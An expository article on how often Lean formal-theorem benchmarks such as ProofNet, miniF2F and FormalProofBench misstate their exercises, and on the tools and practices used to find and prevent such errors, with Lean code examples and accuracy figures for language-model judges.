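*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate courses. Six people with substantial Lean experience wrote the statements, and at least one other person reviewed each problem's English text, informal proof and Lean version. The paper reports no error rate. The set is private to keep it out of training data, so outsiders can't audit most of it.

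One of its published samples omits the condition that a function μ is non-negative, so the Lean lets μ take any real value, including negative ones. In the English, μ assigns a non-negative number to each measurable set. It is finitely additive, so the value of a union of two disjoint sets is the sum of their values, and continuous, in the sense that μ(Bₙ) tends to 0 if the sets Bₙ shrink to the empty set. The exercise is to prove the addition rule for infinitely many disjoint sets when the whole space has a finite value.

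The theorem is still true. Let A₀, A₁, A₂, … be disjoint sets with union A, and let B_N be the union of those from A_N onwards. Then

μ(A) = μ(A₀) + … + μ(A_{N−1}) + μ(B_N)

and μ(B_N) tends to 0, so the partial sums tend to μ(A). Mathlib's infinite sum also requires that the order of the terms doesn't matter. The same argument works for the sets in any order, which settles this too. For non-negative terms the order never matters, so the Lean version requires slightly more work than the exercise. A reader who accepts true generalizations would pass it, as with Axler's exercise 3.8.

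Long and colleagues built CAM-Bench by using language models to turn textbook exercises in optimization and numerical mathematics into 1,000 Lean theorems. Their software first looked up the definitions and assumptions that each exercise takes from earlier pages and added them to the exercise, then translated the expanded text in small pieces. A model reviewed the result at each stage.

The reviewer initially accepted 26.5% of the expanded exercises, marked 13.6% for revision and put 59.9% on hold. Repairs raised the usable share to 54.3%. After translation, the reviewer rejected 7.5% of the candidate Lean declarations, which the team excluded from the released set unless it could correct them. Any errors the reviewer missed would still be in CAM-Bench, and nobody has published a count of them.

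### A comparison with miniF2F

Estimates of the error rate can differ widely even for the same dataset. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) reviewed miniF2F, a set of 488 school-competition problems, and found discrepancies between the English and the Lean in more than half. They released a corrected version, miniF2F-v2. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu estimated that only 15.2% of the statements in DeepSeek's copy of the test half were mismatched. They used an automatic score, but report that experts in another study found a rate within 1.2 percentage points of theirs.

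The copies of miniF2F differ, and the standards for what counts as an error may differ too. For instance, one problem is to prove an inequality for the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds, but several versions include only the inequality. A strict auditor would count the omission as a discrepancy, while one looking for false or distorted claims might not.

The warnings don't help decide between the two figures. The corrected miniF2F-v2 triggers 181 or 193 findings, depending on which of its two forms is checked. An early Lean 4 port, from before its maintainers fixed some statements, triggers only 79.

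### Does curation explain the spread?

Different versions of one dataset provide the best evidence that curation matters, because the exercises stay nearly the same, so the difficulty of the mathematics can't explain the difference in defects. The early port of miniF2F has 13 machine-proved defects, a later revision of that port has 6, and the version corrected by Harmonic, a company that develops a theorem prover, has none.

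Differences between datasets are harder to interpret. Benchmarks with different curators also differ in level, subject, and how much their exercises depend on the surrounding chapter. A language-model judge may also be more reliable on some subjects than others. Seven error rates, including ProofNet's, are too few to separate these influences, so the claim in *Ground False* that curation matters most is plausible, but the paper's published figures don't establish it.

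The available data also don't show whether people or models write better references. ProofNet's human annotators knew Lean well, and more than half of their statements may be unfaithful. FormalMath and CAM-Bench relied on models, but neither has an error rate measured by the same standard as ProofNet's.

Review helps in both cases but misses errors. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of model translations of 227 textbook statements, reports that a majority of human reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful. The study's two-stage review, which begins with a language model, missed about one in six of the errors that people confirmed.

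Filters can also remove valid statements. For *MathlibLemma* (2026), GPT-5.1 proposed new lemmas for Mathlib and then filtered them. Of the rejected statements that were checked, 54% were false and 46% were valid. CAM-Bench's filter removed nearly half of the exercises before translation. A filtered dataset can therefore have a low error rate partly because it leaves out the exercises that are hardest to translate, so its rate may not apply to textbook mathematics in general.

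Curation also includes publishing a dataset where Lean users can correct it. In the ProverBench thread, Eric Wieser argued that Lean users are unlikely to check statements that aren't on GitHub. Poiroux had kept ProofNet# off GitHub to limit contamination, but agreed that a repository there would make it easier to fix further mistakes. The same trade-off applies to FormalProofBench, which is private, so its problems stay out of training data but their accuracy depends on the original reviewers.

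## How can wrong references be found?

Tests in Lean can show that a reference is false or that its hypotheses contradict each other. Auditors also have to compare the reference with the English exercise, because a true reference can still state the wrong theorem.

| Method | What a finding establishes | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the negation | The reference is false | True references, and false ones that are hard to refute |
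| Counterexample search | The reference is false, if Lean confirms the example | Most claims about general spaces or groups |
| Vacuity check | The hypotheses contradict each other | Contradictions that need a longer argument |
| Pattern checker | A condition may be missing | Errors without a suspicious pattern |
| Language model | The Lean may not match the English | Some errors of every type |
| Expert review | An expert considers the reference unfaithful | Errors hidden in library definitions |

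### Proving the statement or its negation

For this test, an auditor asks a prover for a proof of the reference and for a proof of its negation. The faulty version of Rudin's exercise 4.15 claims that every continuous open function on the real line is increasing. The function f(x) = −x refutes it:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ f : ℝ → ℝ, Continuous f → IsOpenMap f → Monotone f := by
  intro h
  have hm := h (fun x => -x) continuous_neg (Homeomorph.neg ℝ).isOpenMap
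  have h01 := hm (show (0 : ℝ) ≤ 1 by norm_num)
  norm_num at h01
```

`intro h` assumes the reference. The next line applies it to the function −x and supplies proofs that this function is continuous and open. Since 0 ≤ 1, it would follow that −0 ≤ −1, which `norm_num` proves false. Anyone can check the error by compiling the proof.

If the prover proves neither the reference nor its negation, the check is inconclusive. If it proves the reference, the reference is true but may still state something different from the informal problem.

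In the thread about ProofNet's corrections, Rute suggested that the benchmark should have asked systems to prove or disprove each theorem. Systems could then solve a false reference by disproving it, and each disproof would also reveal an error.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of research problems formalized in Lean. The collection's maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, on it to look for proofs and disproofs. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find misformalizations.

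A surprisingly easy proof can also expose a statement that is true but too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that a prover called Aristotle solved problem 124 in an online catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems by exploiting a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a different flaw, an unintended extra hypothesis in the Lean statement, but says Aristotle's proof did not use it.

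### Counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses

The counterexample checker by Ammanamanchi and colleagues tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10 and short lists, to find any that satisfy the hypotheses but not the conclusion. Their vacuity checker ignores the conclusion and tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

Both checkers can produce certificates that Lean verifies, but some are more trustworthy than others. The counterexample checker sometimes uses `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. *ProofPatch* therefore reports a statement as "refuted" only if the kernel has checked a proof of the negation. If random testing found the example, the tool labels it a "counterexample candidate".

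*ProofPatch* can also drop a hypothesis and test the theorem without it. For example, n − m + m = n holds for natural numbers with m ≤ n. Without that hypothesis, the tool finds the counterexample n = 0 and m = 1, because Lean computes 0 − 1 + 1 as 1, so the hypothesis is necessary. If a theorem can still be proved without a hypothesis, the reviewer can check whether the English statement contains it. The test works best when the theorem already has a proof, because the tool can retry that proof on the altered version. ProofNet has no such proofs, so an auditor would have to rely on the tool's nine automatic provers and its search for counterexamples.

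Tests of this kind are usually right when they flag a statement, but they miss most errors. Among 1,527 labelled statements, 88% to 96% of those *ProofPatch* flagged were unfaithful, but it flagged only a small share of all the unfaithful ones.

### Pattern checkers

A pattern checker searches a statement for unused variables and for operations that often cause trouble in Lean. The checkers by Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn about a division or a subtraction of natural numbers only if three tactics fail to prove that it is safe. The tactics prove about 60% of the safety conditions that follow from the statement, so the other 40% cause false alarms.

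Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried to remove false alarms by showing each warning and the surrounding code to a language model. They labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 of them justified, meaning that the statement lacked the condition. GPT-5.2 classified 82% of the 55 correctly, only slightly better than the 76% that keeping every warning would achieve. On the whole of ProverBench, filtering cut the number of warnings from 427 to 277. The team says that this removed no known true positives, but it probably removed some unknown ones, since the model dismissed 7 of the 42 justified warnings in the labelled set.

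### How well do language models find mismatches?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on 92 pairs of English and Lean statements, 13 of them from ProofNet. They chose pairs for which they had labels, from sources such as community reports and comparisons between ProofNet and ProofNet#. They asked six questions about each pair, one per type of error, which made 552 judgments. Each question came with a definition and three worked examples.

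GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, found 91% of the labelled errors (recall 0.91), but only 24% of its warnings were right (precision 0.24). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.30, at twice the cost ($13.71 against $6.86).

The table gives each model's F1 score by type of error. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is low if either is low.

| Type of error | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
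|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Missing or incorrect condition (specification) | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Quantifier or indexing | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Wrong type or domain | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Mistranslated goal or premise (formalization) | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Error in the English problem | 0.10 | 0.29 |

A precision of 0.24 means that a reviewer reads about four warnings for each real error found. The published rates imply that roughly 85 of the 552 judgments concerned real errors. GPT-5.2 would have issued about 320 warnings, 77 of them correct, and missed about 8 errors. Without the model, a reviewer would have had to make all 552 judgments, so the model saved about 40% of the work.

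The saving is smaller in a dataset with fewer errors, because GPT-5.2 raised a false alarm in about half of the cases without an error. Suppose an auditor asked the six questions about all 371 ProofNet entries, and 118 of the entries had one error each. At the same rates, the model would find about 107 errors but issue about 1,200 warnings, or 11 for each error found. Reading the 371 pairs without the model might take less time.

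Precision was low partly because Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked the models about one error type at a time and told them to answer "no" if an error belonged to a different type. A model that noticed a real mistake but assigned it to the wrong type therefore raised a false alarm. Since the types overlap, a single question about whether anything is wrong might produce fewer false alarms.

One of the worked examples also wrongly presents a Lean version of Axler's exercise 6.16 as having "all necessary hypotheses". The exercise concerns a subspace U of an inner product space V, which is a vector space with a notion of length and angle. The Lean conclusion, `U.orthogonal = ⊥ ↔ U = ⊤`, means that only the whole space V has no nonzero vector at right angles to it. This is true in finite dimensions, but the Lean version also allows infinite-dimensional spaces, where it can fail. Let V be the space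 of infinite sequences whose squared entries have a finite sum, and let U contain those with only finitely many nonzero entries. A vector at right angles to all of U is at right angles to (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, so each of its entries is 0. But U is not the whole of V, since it leaves out sequences such as 1, 1/2, 1/4, …. The English version also omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional, so comparing the two texts does not reveal the problem, but an attempt to prove the theorem would have.

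*Beyond Compilation* shows how a judge's precision can fall as translation systems make fewer errors. For six of seven older systems, at least 78% of the translations that compiled but were rejected by the study's two judges did contain errors. When GPT-5.2 alone graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a review confirmed only 4 of its 54 rejections. The reviewers were also language models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which had written some of the translations. Still, GPT-5.2 had given different verdicts to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent, which supports the conclusion that many of its rejections were mistakes.

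### Expert review and the Annals theorems

Experts make the final decision in most audits, but they don't always agree. In *Beyond Compilation*, three reviewers judged 59 translations of textbook statements, and each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of them. They disagreed, for example, about a translation of the statement that the map taking x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism. The Lean version states only that the map is injective, but it uses Mathlib's `MonoidHom.inl`, whose type already guarantees that the map is a homomorphism. Two reviewers rejected the translation because it does not state this property, and the third accepted it.

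Experts also miss errors that a model can find later. A team based mainly at Imperial College London spent ten months on the 50 translations in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They reviewed each one for missing hypotheses, incorrect edge cases and differences from the paper before running any model audits.

The researchers gave the model the paper and the Lean file. They told it to look for subtle errors in the theorem and any definitions the theorem relies on, and suggested testing special cases. They also encouraged it to look for a short proof or disproof, since research theorems should not have one. The model wrote its corrections to a separate copy of the files, and the researchers decided which to accept.

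| Result of the model audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the Lean statement | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the printed theorem | 7 |

One of the seven printed theorems bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ. If ℓ = 1, the logarithm is 0 and the inequality fails, so the theorem needs the assumption that ℓ is at least 2, which the paper left implicit.

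Precision and recall can't be calculated from these results because the paper does not report how many of the models' findings the researchers rejected, or how many errors all three audits missed. The conditions also differed from those of the 92-pair test, since the Annals team used newer models, gave them the full context, and let them search for any kind of error. Still, the outcome shows that a model audit can be worth running after careful human review, even if many of its warnings are wrong.

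### The *Ground False* pipeline

*Ground False* combines three of these methods. Its abstract does not give the share of errors each stage found, but the totals limit how many the first stage could have found.

The pipeline begins with provability checks in Lean. Disproving references at this stage could have exposed at most the 104 false ones, which make up 51% of the 204 unfaithful references. Some of the 104 may have been too hard for an automatic prover to disprove, and a later stage would have had to find those.

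In the second stage, a language model judges whether each reference is faithful to its exercise. The other 100 unfaithful references are not false, so either this judge or a person must have found each one, except any that a suspiciously easy proof exposed. Without published figures for the judge's precision and recall, we can't tell how many it found or how many faithful references it wrongly flagged.

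The third stage is human review. Reviewers can dismiss the judge's false alarms and decide how to treat generalizations and unstated conventions. The abstract calls the pipeline "semi-automated", which could mean that they read all 367 references or only those that an earlier stage flagged. If they read only the flagged ones, they would miss any error that both earlier stages missed. Reading all 367 would give them a chance to catch those errors, but the judge would then only have helped them decide where to look first.

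### Formal Conjectures

According to the paper on the Annals dataset, the public Formal Conjectures collection held 3,604 formal statements on 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations, about one for every seven statements. This ratio is not an error rate, because one statement can need several fixes and other errors may remain.

The collection's own paper, *Formal Conjectures*, counts differently. It reports 7,559 statements, of which 2,994 are supporting material such as tests, and 291 misformalizations that have been fixed. Of the 291, 252 (87%) arose in the translation: 140 misrepresented the English, 103 overlooked how Lean represents an object or operation, and 9 were syntax errors. Another 23 came from unstated conventions and 16 from errors in the source.

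Besides running provers, the maintainers require a human review of every contribution and encourage contributors to test new definitions with small theorems. One faulty definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```lean
-- faulty
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
-- repaired
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In Mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i, and the coefficients above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfies the faulty definition. Trying to prove that x + 1 satisfies it would have exposed the mistake. The same method would have helped with Rudin's exercise 2.28, where the condition meant to define perfect sets should exclude {0}, but the version with `ClusterPt` includes it.

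Errors remain despite these precautions. The maintainers chose a fixed set of 100 statements for comparing provers and later audited it. They found 14 unfaithful statements, of which 4 were unprovable, 3 were weaker than intended, and 7 differed slightly in meaning but were at least as difficult as the intended statements. They describe 14% as a lower bound on the share of unfaithful statements.

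### Why a proof is strong but incomplete evidence

A Lean proof of a reference from the standard axioms rules out the most damaging kind of error, a reference that no system could prove. When an exercise is a known theorem, trying to prove its reference is a reasonable test, and failure to find a proof is a reason to recheck the reference.

If ProofNet admitted only references with proofs, it would exclude the 104 that *Ground False* counts as false, but up to 100 of the other 263 (38%) would still be unfaithful.

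*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar result for machine-written statements. An automatic check classified 73.6% of 314 proved statements as true and non-trivial, but only about 43% were faithful, according to a rough estimate based on one person's audit of 45 examples. For a problem with the answer 129, one statement claimed only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true but has nothing to do with the problem.

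Proofs can still help a reviewer judge faithfulness. If a proof is much shorter than the textbook's, or never uses an important hypothesis, the reference may be too weak. The original reference about groups of order 312 would have failed such a review, because it can be proved by taking p = 5, without the counting argument.

The corrected miniF2F-v2 was meant to include proofs as well as repaired statements, and *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), which introduced it, describes both as fully verified. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues report 8 machine-proved defects in each of its two forms, 3 of them counterexamples. A statement can't have both a valid Lean proof and a genuine counterexample, so either those three statements had no such proof or the checker was wrong about them. Publishing the proof file beside each statement would let users settle such questions themselves.

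### Release practices

Some errors are cheap to prevent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching off auto-implicit, the setting that turns undeclared names into variables, with one line at the top of the file:

```lean
set_option autoImplicit false
```

A compiler that rejects undeclared variables would have exposed the stray `z` in the ProverBench problem about 4kxy − 1. It would not have caught the misplaced `P` in Rudin's exercise 2.27, because `P` is declared.

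They also advise against axioms in problem files and prefer `proof_wanted` to `sorry`. Later proofs can use a theorem that ends in `sorry` as if it had been proved, so a prover could prove the problem by citing it. With `proof_wanted`, Lean checks the statement without adding it to the available theorems.

A release should name the Lean and Mathlib versions used to check its statements, because library changes can alter a theorem's meaning without changing its text. Formal Conjectures puts the version in the name of each frozen release, such as `bench-v1-lean4.27.0`. The maintainers never edit a frozen release and put corrections in the next one. This keeps scores comparable, but the 14 unfaithful statements stay in the first release, so users also need a list of known errors.

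For each correction, a change log should give the old statement, the new one and the reason for the change. ProofNet# has no such log. Corrections to Formal Conjectures leave a public record because they go through pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can read and discuss before the maintainers accept them.

Someone also has to decide which statements to review again after an update. *ProofPatch* stores each reviewer's decision with a fingerprint of the Lean statement and of the project definitions it depends on. If one of those definitions changes, the tool sends the decision back to the reviewer, even if the theorem's text is the same. In a test on 229 pairs of successive Mathlib versions, it sent back 118 of 12,898 simulated decisions. Each method that compared only text either missed at least 38 of those 118 or sent back at least 13 times as many decisions.

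The tool would not save this work when the maintainers of a benchmark such as ProofNet upgrade Mathlib. It treats Mathlib as part of the fixed environment for projects that depend on it, so every decision needs review again under a new version. The maintainers would have to recheck all the references or keep the old version.
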